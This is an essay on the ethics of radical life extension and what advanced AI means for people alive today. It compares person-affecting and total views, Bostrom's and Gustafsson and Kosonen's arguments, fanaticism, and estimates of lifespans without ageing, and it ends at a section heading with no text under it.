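# Radical life extension and the stakes of advanced AI for people alive today

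## What present people stand to lose or gain from AI

Radical life extension, meaning technology that would let people live for centuries or longer, does not yet exist. Worldwide life expectancy at birth was 73.3 years in 2024, and the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that it will rise to about 77 by 2054. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, could speed up medicine enough to cure all diseases and restore old people's youthful vigour. Superintelligence could also kill everyone. People alive today could therefore lose the few decades of life they already expect, or gain a far longer life that most of them do not expect.

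How heavily this should weigh in decisions about AI is partly a moral question, about whose lives count.

### Whose lives count

Suppose a couple could have a child who would live happily for seventy years. They decide not to, and this affects no one else. Is that a loss?

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, counting people who do not yet exist, so it is worse if a child who would have had seventy good years is never born. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, so the child's birth would not have made the outcome better, since the child does not exist to miss those years. The philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote about the question from 1967 onwards, later said his main point was that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy but not to creating happy people.

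Thornley points out in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that the person-affecting answer rests on two separate claims. The first is that an outcome can't be better unless it is better for some person. The second is that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. Someone who accepts the first and rejects the second can still count it as a loss when a child is never born, because existence would have been good for the child.

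Person-affecting views also differ over who counts. The simplest version, which matters most in the debate about life extension, counts only people who already exist. This seems harsh, since it gives no weight to a baby due next year. A more generous version counts everyone who will exist whatever we choose, but this may add few people. Gustafsson and Kosonen note in *Prudential Longtermism* that our acts affect who comes to exist later, so each thing we might do leads to a different set of future people. The existence of almost everyone in the distant future therefore depends on what we do now.

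Both families of views have implications that are hard to accept. If merely possible people don't matter, it is hard to explain why creating miserable people is wrong, so many philosophers count the bad lives we might create but not the good ones. In a case Thornley imagines, everyone now alive could accept a life barely worth living to slightly raise the chance that humanity lasts another billion years. If that future would be good enough, the total view implies that they should, even if the chance rises by only eight in ten million. Ordinary people seem undecided. For *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4.

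The disagreement over one child grows much larger when the question is about everyone who might ever live. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) lists scenarios for the number of future lives. In the smallest, Earth supports ten billion lives per century for another million years, for a total of 10¹⁴. In the largest, digital minds live across the Milky Way, and the total is 10⁴⁵. Numbers like these support longtermism, the view that the expected value of our acts depends mainly on their effects in the far future. (Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability.) In Thornley's example, a $4,500 donation to a malaria charity saves a child who goes on to live seventy years. The same donation to an organisation that works against nuclear catastrophe raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion.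 If survival would bring 10¹⁷ further lives of seventy years each, the second donation adds 700 years of life in expectation, ten times as many as the first. Someone with a person-affecting view can reply that almost all of those 700 years would belong to people who need never exist.

### What extinction costs

Greaves and MacAskill accept that on the person-affecting approach early extinction is in itself "at worst neutral". The qualifier "in itself" sets aside the harm of any deaths that bring extinction about. If humanity ended because everyone freely chose to have no children, there might be nobody for whom this was worse. But if a catastrophe killed eight billion people, the harm on this approach would be the life those people lost.

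Bostrom estimates that people alive today have an average of 40 years left to live. He subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounds. For 8.2 billion people, the total is about 330 billion life-years. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, does the same calculation with the mean age, 38, and gets 32.5 years each, or a total of 247 billion. Both methods are rough and probably give figures that are a little low, because a 38-year-old has already survived childhood and can expect to live past the average for newborns.

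On the total view, these 330 billion life-years are a tiny fraction of what is at stake. Even Greaves and MacAskill's most modest scenario, at seventy years per life, contains about 7 × 10¹⁵ life-years, some 20,000 times as many.

Extinction still matters a great deal to someone who counts only existing people. Each percentage point of extinction risk means an expected loss of 3.3 billion life-years among them, as much as the deaths of 82 million people of average age. Lewis estimated the cost of preventing such losses, assuming a 1% chance of extinction over the century and a programme costing a billion dollars a year that would cut that risk by a hundredth, to 0.99%. His average estimate was $9,200 per life-year saved, which compares well with health spending in rich countries but badly with the best charities in poor ones. The programme would be proportionally more cost-effective if the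 starting risk were higher, and most estimates of the risk from AI are well above 1%. Even so, the result is similar to the one Bostrom (2003) reached for ordinary lifespans, that extinction is a very important concern but not an overriding one.

A thought experiment of Derek Parfit's separates the two ways of thinking by comparing no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Going from none to 80% adds four times as many deaths as going from 80% to everybody. But for anyone who counts future generations fully, the last step is far worse, because humanity could recover from the loss of 80%. When Schubert and colleagues put a version of this to the British public, only 23% of the 213 people who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order thought the last step was the bigger one. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider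 the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they described a very good future, so the first result doesn't show that most people hold a person-affecting view. In Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), one of the reasons participants endorsed most strongly was the loss of all human progress, which is separate from both the harm to the victims and the number of missing lives. Some philosophers would agree with them. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes a position on which humanity is worth conserving as something valuable that already exists.

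All the person-affecting estimates above assume that people alive today have forty years left to live. If they have a thousand instead, they would lose twenty-five times as much from extinction, about 8 × 10¹² life-years, even with no future people counted. But longer potential lives also increase the loss from every other early death, so preventing extinction does not necessarily become twenty-five times as important relative to everything else. A child who dies of malaria the year before a cure for ageing arrives also loses a thousand years. Radical life extension can therefore count in favour of speed as well as caution in developing AI.

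### Caution and speed

The mortality hazard is the chance of dying per year. If it stayed constant, life expectancy would be one divided by the hazard, so a hazard of 2.5% a year would give 40 years and a hazard of 0.1% would give 1,000. But the hazard climbs steeply with age. These calculations treat ending ageing as holding everyone's hazard at that of a healthy young adult. To account for quality of life, some calculations use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year in full health counts as 1 and a year half as good counts as 0.5.

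The potential loss depends on P(doom), the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Nobody knows how high it is. The largest body of expert opinion comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose answers Kauk (2026) reanalysed in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Among 1,321 respondents, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0 to 70%. The median is fairly stable under rewording. Three of the four versions of the question gave 5% and one gave 10%, according to the survey *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey. This agreement doesn't show that the respondents are right, and their answers correspond only loosely to P(doom). The question Kauk used covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, and people could survive disempowerment,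 conceivably for a long time. It also concerns the overall probability of disaster, whereas a decision to launch depends on the probability of disaster if someone does launch.

The case for caution is that delay could lower this probability by giving researchers more time to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a delay and argues that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. It cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who has put it at 10 to 25%.

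The case for developing AI quickly is that people die while they wait for it. INED's *All countries*, a table of UN projections from the French demographic institute, gives a world death rate for 2026 of 7.7 per thousand. In a population of 8.3 billion, that is about 64 million deaths a year, or 175,000 a day, close to the 170,000 that Bostrom uses. He answers the slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence everyone dies by saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, only more slowly. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill her at once, but without it she faces a small risk of death every day, and the risks add up. It might be wise for her to wait for a better surgeon, but she could die before the operation.

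How much present people would lose from delaying superintelligence depends on whether it would end ageing. On a crude calculation, if a launch would either kill everyone or end ageing at once, a one-year delay would deprive 0.77% of the population of their chance at a very long life. To make up for this, the delay would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by roughly 0.77 percentage points, or slightly less, because the launch might have killed those people anyway. If superintelligence would do nothing about ageing or disease, the people who die during the year would have died in any case. They would lose almost nothing from the delay, so a much smaller reduction in risk would justify it. On the total view, a delay loses little in either case, because a few years are trivial compared with a future of a million years.

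### The argument in four premises

Gustafsson and Kosonen put the question one person at a time. Prudential value is how good something is for one particular person. Prudential Longtermism is true of her if our acts affect her expected well-being mainly through the far future, which they take to begin a hundred years from now. For someone certain to be dead by then, it is false on any ordinary understanding of well-being. For it to be true of people now alive because of AI, four things have to hold, at least with some probability:

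1. Aligned AI could end ageing in time for people now alive.
2. Those people would then live very long.
3. The person who lives on would be them in the sense that matters.
4. The added years would be worth having.

The evidence on timing comes from the biology of ageing and from forecasts of AI and medicine. The science could succeed and still come too late. Gustafsson and Kosonen mention the worry that treatments might have to begin at a very young age, which would leave out today's adults.

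Actuarial estimates of how long people would live without ageing run from several hundred years to well over a thousand. They are based on the death rates of young adults in ordinary years, so they leave out great wars and global catastrophes, which a person is much more likely to face in a thousand years than in eighty.

Death rates and laboratory results cannot settle whether the survivor would still be you in the sense that matters. The evidence on that question is philosophical argument, much of it about imaginary cases. The relation that matters in survival is the one that makes it rational to care about a future person as you care about yourself. It might be psychological connectedness, meaning direct links such as memory, or psychological continuity, meaning an overlapping chain of such links. A woman may remember being ten when she is forty, and being forty when she is eighty, but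 at eighty remember nothing of being ten. She is then continuous with the child but, as far as memory goes, no longer connected to her. Over a thousand years the two relations could diverge widely. Whether the survivor would still be you matters even more for uploading, in which a computer would run a simulation from a scan of someone's brain.

Arguments about boredom and studies of how long people want to live both bear on whether the extra years would be worth having. The philosopher Larry Temkin fears that a very long life would become boring, and says he has grown tired of the rock music of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest in response that he try new music.

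Gustafsson and Kosonen claim only that a small chance of life extension can be enough when the possible gain is so large, not that any form of it is likely to work. A one-in-ten chance of a thousand extra years is worth a hundred years in expectation, more than twice what the average person now has left. But doubts about the value of those years multiply. If your later self matters only half as much to you as your present self, and the later years are only half as good, the hundred years shrink to twenty-five, less than the forty you would be risking.

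## The philosophical argument that existing people have vast stakes

Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short paper mostly about people who do not exist yet. He concludes that on the total view, safety matters far more than speed. On a person-affecting view, he gives speed more weight, because people now alive might live long enough to benefit from very advanced technology or might die just before it arrives.

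### Speed and safety in *Astronomical Waste*

Bostrom begins with the starlight that now goes unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each one, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If each person lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster prevents more than ten trillion possible lives. The figure rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second if the civilisation uses the stars' energy to run human minds on computers.

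Bostrom argues that total utilitarians should want technology developed as safely as possible, even if this takes much longer. He reduces their task to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", where existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Suppose that the stars would support the same amount of well-being every year for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total, and lowering existential risk by one percentage point would gain 1%, so the two would cancel out. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom estimates that this reduction in risk is worth a delay of over ten million years. No realistic policy would delay technology by more than a few decades, so for a total utilitarian almost any effect on existential risk outweighs any effect on timing.

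On a person-affecting view, those trillions of possible lives don't count. If everyone now alive will die at the usual age, preventing extinction becomes one important cause among several. But some of them might survive until humanity is technologically mature, and Bostrom thinks we should give this a probability of at least 1%. He argues that predictions about technology have such a poor record that nobody should be more than 99% sure the necessary breakthroughs won't come within a lifetime. That is a good reason to avoid extreme confidence, but it doesn't explain why the minimum should be 1% rather than 0.1%.

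The argument also depends on how much such a future would be worth to the people who reached it. Extra money does less and less for people once they have met their basic needs, and Bostrom points out that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom sees no clear reason why the value of these must fall off sharply. This premise greatly affects the stakes, because a 1% chance of a billion years is worth ten million years if every happy year is worth as much as the last, but only five years if the value of extra life levels off at the equivalent of 500 ordinary years.

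Bostrom concludes that a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance safety against speed. Let *s* be the probability that humanity avoids catastrophe, and *a* the probability that a particular woman lives until the technology arrives. A total utilitarian cares about *s*, but the woman's own chance of a very long life is *a* × *s*. Suppose a thirty-year delay would raise *s* from 80% to 90% and lower *a* from 90% to 60%. A total utilitarian would favour the delay, but it would be worse for her because her chance would fall from 72% to 54%.

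Whether she could live for a thousand years or a million makes almost no difference to this comparison, provided that both are far longer than the life she would otherwise have. A longer possible life makes dying during the wait and dying because of AI worse in the same proportion, so whether to hurry depends on how quickly people die while they wait and how quickly the danger from AI falls.

### One person at a time

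Bostrom adds up benefits across people, so his argument applies most directly to utilitarians. Gustafsson and Kosonen start from a single person, which lets them extend the argument to other moral views. Prudential Longtermism is the claim that our acts influence a person's expected well-being mainly through the far future. The far future accounts for more of this influence than the next hundred years in the weak form of the claim, and for overwhelmingly more in the strong form. The claim can be true of a healthy twenty-year-old but false of a very old person.

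A long life expectancy isn't enough to make Prudential Longtermism true. Our acts must also affect how long or how well the person lives in the far future. If her later centuries were bound to be neither good nor bad for her, nothing we did now could make them better, and Prudential Longtermism would be false however long she lived. Gustafsson and Kosonen also set aside one way it could be true of people who die at eighty. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that many of our activities are valuable to us now partly because later generations will carry them on. If he is right, a person's present well-being could depend on a future she never sees. But Scheffler denies that this gives her self-interested reasons, and the case for Prudential Longtermism relies on her being alive to enjoy the future.

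If Prudential Longtermism is true of a purely self-interested person, she should judge her acts mainly by their far-future effects. But her influence over that future may be very small. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, spending $10,000 on AI safety would lower the chance of extinction from AI this century by about one in ten billion. If avoiding extinction would give her another thousand years, the donation would add about three seconds to her expected life. Nearly all of that gain would come more than a century from now, but she would benefit more from spending the money on a holiday.

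Person-affecting utilitarianism adds up the gains to everyone now alive, so the same donation to AI safety looks much better. If 8.2 billion people each stood to gain a thousand years, it would be worth about 820 life-years. Kosonen estimates that $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation would save 2.5 lives, which comes to 2,500 life-years if the people saved would also live for another thousand years. But the estimate for AI safety is deliberately low, since it assumes a 0.1% risk of extinction from AI. If the risk were 5% and the donation reduced it by the same proportion, the figure would be 41,000 life-years. Even if only one person in ten lived for another thousand years and the rest lived for another forty, the long-lived tenth would have about three-quarters of all the remaining life-years.

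Some person-affecting views compare people's losses one by one instead of adding them up. Parfit's Minimax Loss principle, for example, tells us to make the largest loss that any one person suffers as small as possible. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that such views also lead to longtermism, because the strongest complaints will come from people for whom Prudential Longtermism is true. Someone who misses a thousand years loses far more than someone who misses forty. But if we discount each complaint by its probability, missing a 1% chance of a thousand years counts as a loss of only ten years. A patient who will certainly lose forty years then has the stronger complaint, as long as the other person's chance of the long life is below 4%.

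Common-sense morality allows or requires us to put family and friends first, and they too could have most of their expected well-being in the far future. Relatives may still want different things, since a six-year-old can probably wait twenty years for safer AI and her grandfather probably can't. Gustafsson and Kosonen think Prudential Longtermism is fairly implausible for non-human animals, so the argument may be weaker on views that give most of the weight to animals. They add that people with very long futures might still outweigh the animals.

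Longtermism based on these considerations would still give priority to protecting humanity from extinction, but also to research on life extension. It would make avoiding an early death more urgent, since how bad it is to die depends largely on how good the rest of one's life would have been. Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss AI only in a brief remark in brackets, where they say that Prudential Longtermism would recommend more willingness to take existential risks with AI than ordinary longtermism does, because fast progress plausibly raises the chance that life extension comes in time. They do not say how much risk would be acceptable. Ordinary longtermism tolerates almost none for the sake of speed, so a person could accept more risk than that and still be very cautious.

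### Small chances of enormous gains

Multiplying a small probability by an enormous gain can lead to strange conclusions. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 99.9%. You accept, and he keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade seems worth taking, so you continue. After 50,000 trades, your ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and you die shortly afterwards. Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, notes that you could have stopped at ten billion years with a chance of success above 99%.

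Philosophers call a view fanatical if it ranks any chance of a good enough outcome, however tiny, above any finite benefit you could have for certain. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only two ways to avoid this, both uncomfortable. You can be what they call timid, and at some point refuse even a minute extra risk for any gain, however large. Or you can deny transitivity, and hold that one prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

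Gustafsson and Kosonen answer the charge of fanaticism in a footnote. They say that people who depart from expected utility theory are vulnerable to money pumps. Gustafsson (2022) explains how a money pump works in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose you prefer C to A, B to C, and A to B. If you start with A, you will swap it for C, and then C for B. A trader then offers you A back for a small fee. You prefer A to B, so you pay, and you end up with A again but less money.

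This is a serious problem for someone with circular preferences, but it doesn't show that she should maximise her expected number of happy years. Expected utility theory requires her to maximise expected value on some consistent scale, and that scale can have a ceiling. Suppose she values *n* further years at *n*/(*n* + 1000). More years are always better for her, but no lifespan is ever worth more than 1. Forty certain years are worth 0.038, so she will never give them up for less than a 3.8% chance of a longer life, even one of a trillion years. The devil can't lead her to her death, and this money pump doesn't work on her. As Kosonen points out, the standard versions of expected utility theory usually require a ceiling of some kind.

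The dispute therefore depends on Bostrom's premise that the value of added life need not fall off sharply. Beckstead and Thomas mention that boredom might eventually make more years worth almost nothing. They are sceptical, and add that the same paradox arises for goods such as saving lives, where boredom is no answer. But a view that counts only existing people considers a fixed number of lives, so if the value of each life is capped, the total is capped too. On the total view, adding more people can still raise the total beyond any such cap.

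Fanatics can also fall victim to a money pump. Kosonen describes a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is two happy lives if this takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. The expected prize is infinite, so a fanatic prefers a ticket for this game to any finite prize. Suppose she holds a slightly better ticket, which gives one extra life. Her winnings will be finite, so after seeing them she would pay $100 to swap them for a ticket to the ordinary game. If she foresees this, she will pay $50 in advance to rule out the swap, even though she could have kept her winnings for free. Gustafsson's book covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, which excludes this one, and critics can doubt whether we can learn much about finite choices from infinite games.

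Beckstead and Thomas also argue that anyone who accepts fanaticism must rank an arbitrarily small chance of an infinite benefit above any finite one. Such a person could value a religious promise of eternal life above any medical treatment, however unlikely she thought the promise was. Partly for this reason, Bostrom restricts his 2026 paper to ordinary considerations. He notes that a person's expected lifespan might otherwise be infinite with or without superintelligence.

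Philosophers still disagree, and Kosonen calls the debate inconclusive. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that the most general objections to moderate views also apply to fanatical ones, so we have little reason to give up common sense. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a middle position. He thinks rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but that in real-world conditions any reasonable view must very often rank options by expected value.

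How much this matters for life extension depends on how small the chance is. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day. Condorcet proposed one in 144,768. Bostrom's 1% is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, and people insure their houses against smaller risks. On Gustafsson and Kosonen's figures, anti-ageing medicine by itself would need about an 8% chance of working to support the weak form of Prudential Longtermism, which is not a tiny probability. The charge of fanaticism is more serious for the strong form, which relies on enormous amounts of future life, such as the lives of a vast number of computer copies of one person.

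Gustafsson and Kosonen also discuss a stranger objection, which they call the Prudential Doomsday Argument. Suppose you should reason as if the present moment were a random sample from all the moments of your life. You would be certain to find yourself under 80 if your life will last 80 years, but the chance would be only 8% if it will last 1,000. Finding yourself under 80 therefore lowers an initial 1% probability of living to 1,000 to about 0.08%. For longer lifespans, the probability falls in proportion to the length. Starting from 1%, the possibility of an extremely long life would therefore never add more than about ten months to your life expectancy, even if that life lasted a billion years.

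Bostrom responds to arguments of this kind by treating the present moment as a sample from everyone's moments, not just your own. Long lives contain more moments, which cancels the penalty on long lifespans. Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that this works only if we already know how long people live on average. We know this for an ordinary ten-year-old, so she need not worry that she will die young, but nobody knows the average lifespan in a world that might cure ageing. Gustafsson and Kosonen leave the objection open. It relies on a disputed rule for reasoning about one's own place in time, and it would need a much better defence before it could outweigh direct evidence about medicine.

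### Waiting to find out

Someone could accept that she has a real chance of living for a thousand years and still see no reason to do anything about it yet. Within an ordinary lifetime she will find out whether medicine can end ageing. If it can, she can plan for later centuries then. If she starts now and the cure never comes, she may waste part of the only life she has, for example by putting off having children. Even if she were guaranteed a thousand years, she would gain little from planning nine centuries ahead, since she could revise her plans as she went along.

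This is sensible advice about careers, savings and most other plans, but it fails when waiting could destroy the option she is waiting for, as when a woman dies at 88, two years before a treatment that would have saved her. The first treatments may matter most, since Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that anti-ageing medicine could give people several hundred more years in which to develop other ways of surviving. She has to stay alive until those treatments arrive, without knowing beforehand whether the effort will be worthwhile.

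Suppose someone with forty years left is considering a hobby that carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of death each year. Each year of the hobby would shorten their expected life by about 15 days. If they also have a 10% chance of living for another thousand years instead of forty, the loss rises to about 50 days. That might be enough to change their mind, though they already had reasons to avoid the risk. For most personal decisions, Prudential Longtermism strengthens familiar advice about health and safety but suggests little that is new.

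Trying to survive the next few decades can count as longtermist under Gustafsson and Kosonen's definition, even though people have always done it, because the definition depends on when the benefits come. If a treatment in 2060 lets someone live until 3000, most of its benefit to her lies in the far future, even though she needed it within an ordinary lifetime. But she will also need food every month until 3000, and missing any one month's food would kill her. Crediting the treatment and each month of food with the rest of her life would count the same centuries many times over. It is more sensible to compare her prospects with and without a particular act, given what she and others are likely to do next.

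Decisions about research and AI are harder to postpone than personal plans. If today's adults wait for proof that ageing is curable before they fund the research, many of them will be dead when it succeeds. Launching an unsafe superintelligence would be even harder to undo, because if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. The case for waiting to launch is strong because researchers can use the time to find out whether a system is safe, and a launch that looks wise today will usually still be possible next year.

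But waiting is also irreversible for the people who die in the meantime. A short delay can still be worthwhile if researchers use it to learn how to avoid catastrophe. If they have stopped learning anything useful, more people die during further delay without AI becoming any safer.

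## How long people would live if ageing stopped

If ageing stopped, people would still die in accidents, by violence and from infections, and over many centuries even small risks add up. If we assume people would keep the death rate of young adults, estimates of how long they would live depend on which group of young adults we choose.

### From death rates to lifespans

Bostrom uses the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, which is about 0.05 to 0.08% a year. Most of these deaths have external causes. He settles on 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1 / 0.0007). The ends of his range give 2,000 and 1,250 years. Gustafsson and Kosonen use 0.13%, the death rate of Americans aged 30 in 2019. The extra 0.06 percentage points cut the estimate nearly in half, to 770 years. Their group is a few years older than Bostrom's and includes people who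 were already ill.

Both figures are averages, and most people would die sooner, because a minority who live several times as long raise the average. At Gustafsson and Kosonen's rate, half of people would be dead after about 530 years. They calculate that 27% would reach 1,000 and about two in a million would reach 10,000. At Bostrom's rate, half would live to about 990, but one in ten would die within 150 years.

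Preventing accidents would matter far more if people didn't age. An adult's chance of dying currently doubles about every eight years, so halving it at every age would add only about eight years to life expectancy. Without ageing, halving it would double life expectancy from 1,400 years to 2,800. Bostrom calls his figure conservative partly because superintelligence could also prevent many deaths from infections, accidents and suicidal depression. But he assumes everyone in the world would become as safe as healthy young adults in rich countries.

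When risk varies between people, the average lifespan can also be longer than the average death rate implies. If half of a population had a 0.02% risk of dying each year and the other half 0.12%, the average would be 0.07%, the same as Bostrom's. The lower-risk half would live for 5,000 years on average and the others for about 830, so the average lifespan would be about 2,900 years.

### How likely success has to be

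These lifespans determine how likely anti-ageing medicine must be for a person's far future to matter more than her next hundred years. Gustafsson and Kosonen call the probability *q*, and count the medicine as working only if she gets to use it herself. Without it, they assume that she has 50 years left, the life expectancy of an American aged 30. With it, she can expect to live for 93.7 of the next 100 years and for about 675 years after that. Her expected years in the far future are then 675*q*. Her expected years in the next century are 93.7*q* if the medicine works, plus 50(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. Weak Prudential Longtermism holds for her when

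675*q* > 93.7*q* + 50(1 − *q*),

which is true if *q* is above about 8%.

The threshold falls to about 4% at Bostrom's lower death rate. It is also lower for older people, because they have fewer ordinary years to weigh against the long life. It is about 2% for someone with 12 years left, although that person is also less likely to survive until the medicine exists.

Strong Prudential Longtermism is much harder to satisfy. Gustafsson and Kosonen require the far future to contain 10,000 times as many of a person's expected years as the next century, and admit that this number is somewhat arbitrary. Even if anti-ageing medicine were certain to work, the ratio would be less than eight at the death rate they use. To reach 10,000, a person would need a life expectancy of about a million years, which means an annual risk of death of at most one in a million. That is 700 times lower than the risk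 Bostrom assumes. If the medicine had only a 10% chance of working, the risk would need to be below one in five million.

Cryonics, the storage of a body or brain at very low temperature in the hope of reviving it later, would not get around this limit. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that a revived person could still suffer an injury that completely destroyed the brain. The risk of that would also have to be no more than one in a million a year. They think the strong claim needs something more radical, such as running many copies of a person on computers.

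### Risks to everyone at once

Young adults' death rates come from years without a global catastrophe, so they leave out that risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.18% a year, more than twice the 0.07% that Bostrom allows for all other causes of death. Gustafsson and Kosonen mention Ord's estimate but leave it out of their figure, and Bostrom does not add it to his. As a rough calculation, adding it to Bostrom's figure gives a total risk of 0.25% a year. If that risk never fell, life expectancy would be about 400 years instead of 1,400. Someone who could die only in such a catastrophe would live for about 550 years on average.

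The same addition raises the threshold for Weak Prudential Longtermism. With Bostrom's death rate, anti-ageing medicine would need about an 18% chance of working instead of 4%. With Gustafsson and Kosonen's rate, it would need about a 25% chance instead of 8%.

Ord's number is a personal judgement. He says his estimates show the right order of magnitude, but each could easily be three times too high or too low. If the same is true of the total, life expectancy could be anywhere between about 130 and 790 years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether anyone can know these risks even to within a factor of three. It also notes that Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent collapse and permanent dystopia, which some people could survive for a long time. That makes 0.18% too high as a risk of death, but the figure also excludes disasters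 from which humanity would recover. If wars and pandemics killed one person in twenty each century, they alone would cut life expectancy from 1,400 years to about 820.

Much of Ord's total comes from AI. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he restated his main estimates as 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and thought that none of them had changed much. If ageing ends because a launch of superintelligence went well, most of the AI risk may already be over. Excluding AI risk leaves a risk of about 7% a century from everything else, and a life expectancy of about 680 years. An aligned superintelligence might also lower the remaining risks. Bostrom suggests that it could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons.

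Life expectancy depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. If the full risk of one in six per century continued for one century and then disappeared, someone with Bostrom's death rate could expect to live for about 1,200 years. If it continued for five centuries, she could expect about 690. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines the same issue for humanity as a whole. Humanity can expect to survive for four more centuries if the risk stays at 20% per century, and for nearly a thousand centuries if it stays at 0.1%. Thorstad thinks the "time of perils" hypothesis is probably false. It holds that the risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries.

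His model implies, uncomfortably for pessimists about the future, that removing the danger for one century gains little if it will be high in every other century, because a later catastrophe will probably undo the benefit. Similarly, removing this century's extinction risk would give someone who doesn't age about 70 more years if the risk returned afterwards, but about 230 if it never did. Living for a thousand years therefore depends on what Ord calls existential security, a state in which these risks are low and stay low. Even that might not be enough for the strong claim, because a 1 in 1,000 risk of nuclear catastrophe per century is 1 in 100,000 a year, which by itself is ten times the limit.

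### How the stakes compare

The following table compares these lifespans with the numbers that longtermists use. It assumes that 8.2 billion people are alive today and counts every year of life equally.

| Scenario | Life-years | Multiple of ordinary lifespans |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today each live another 40 years | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| They each live another 400 years | 3.3 × 10¹² | 10 |
| They each live another 1,400 years | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 35 |
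| Earth supports 10¹⁴ future lives of 70 years | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 21,000 |
| People alive today each live another billion years | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 25 million |
| 10²³ people live in the Virgo Supercluster for one century | 10²⁵ | 30 trillion |

Stopping ageing would make the stakes for people alive today about 35 times as large. Those stakes would still be about 1/600 of the life in the smallest future that Greaves and MacAskill consider, in which humanity stays on Earth for another million years. The settled supercluster described in *Astronomical Waste* would contain as much life as is at stake for people alive today in four thousandths of a second, even if ageing stopped.

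If everyone alive today lived for a billion years, they would live about a thousand times as many years in total as everyone in that million-year future on Earth. This would require each person's annual risk of death to be one in a billion. Even then, the supercluster would match their total in about 43 minutes. So on the total view, radical life extension for existing people hardly changes what is at stake. It matters much more on a person-affecting view, which gives no weight to the rows about future people.

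### What longer lives change

People who hold a person-affecting view still have to compare preventing extinction with other ways of helping people. Lewis estimated that a programme to prevent extinction would cost $9,200 per life-year saved, counting 32.5 lost years for each person. If survivors would live for 1,400 years, the same programme would save 43 times as many life-years, at about $210 each.

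Many other ways of helping people would not become more valuable if ageing stopped. Relieving someone's chronic pain for a year does the same good whether she will live for 40 more years or 1,400. Relative to causes like this one, reducing extinction risk would become 43 times as valuable as it is now.

Saving a child from malaria is different, because the child might also live to see the end of ageing. Kosonen's figure of 2.5 lives saved per $10,000 works out to $4,000 per life, or about $62 per life-year if the child lives another 65 years. If there is a 50% chance that superintelligence ends ageing within the child's lifetime, the child can expect about 730 years of life, and the cost falls to about $5.50 per life-year. Malaria work is then still about 40 times as cost-effective as Lewis's programme, down from about 150 times before counting the possible end of ageing.

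The gap narrows because preventing an AI catastrophe saves people when a cure for ageing is most likely. The child saved from malaria today might die before superintelligence arrives, whereas in this example everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life. If superintelligence could not end ageing, this advantage would disappear.

How likely the catastrophe is and how soon it might come can matter more than how long people would live. If the risk were 5% instead of 1%, and fell within the next twenty years instead of being spread over a century, each year of Lewis's programme would save 25 times as many life-years, at a cost of about $8.50 each, close to the figure for malaria. This still assumes that a billion dollars a year can cut the risk by a hundredth. Lewis took that number from work on biological risks, and it may not hold for AI.

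### Is being young evidence against a long life?

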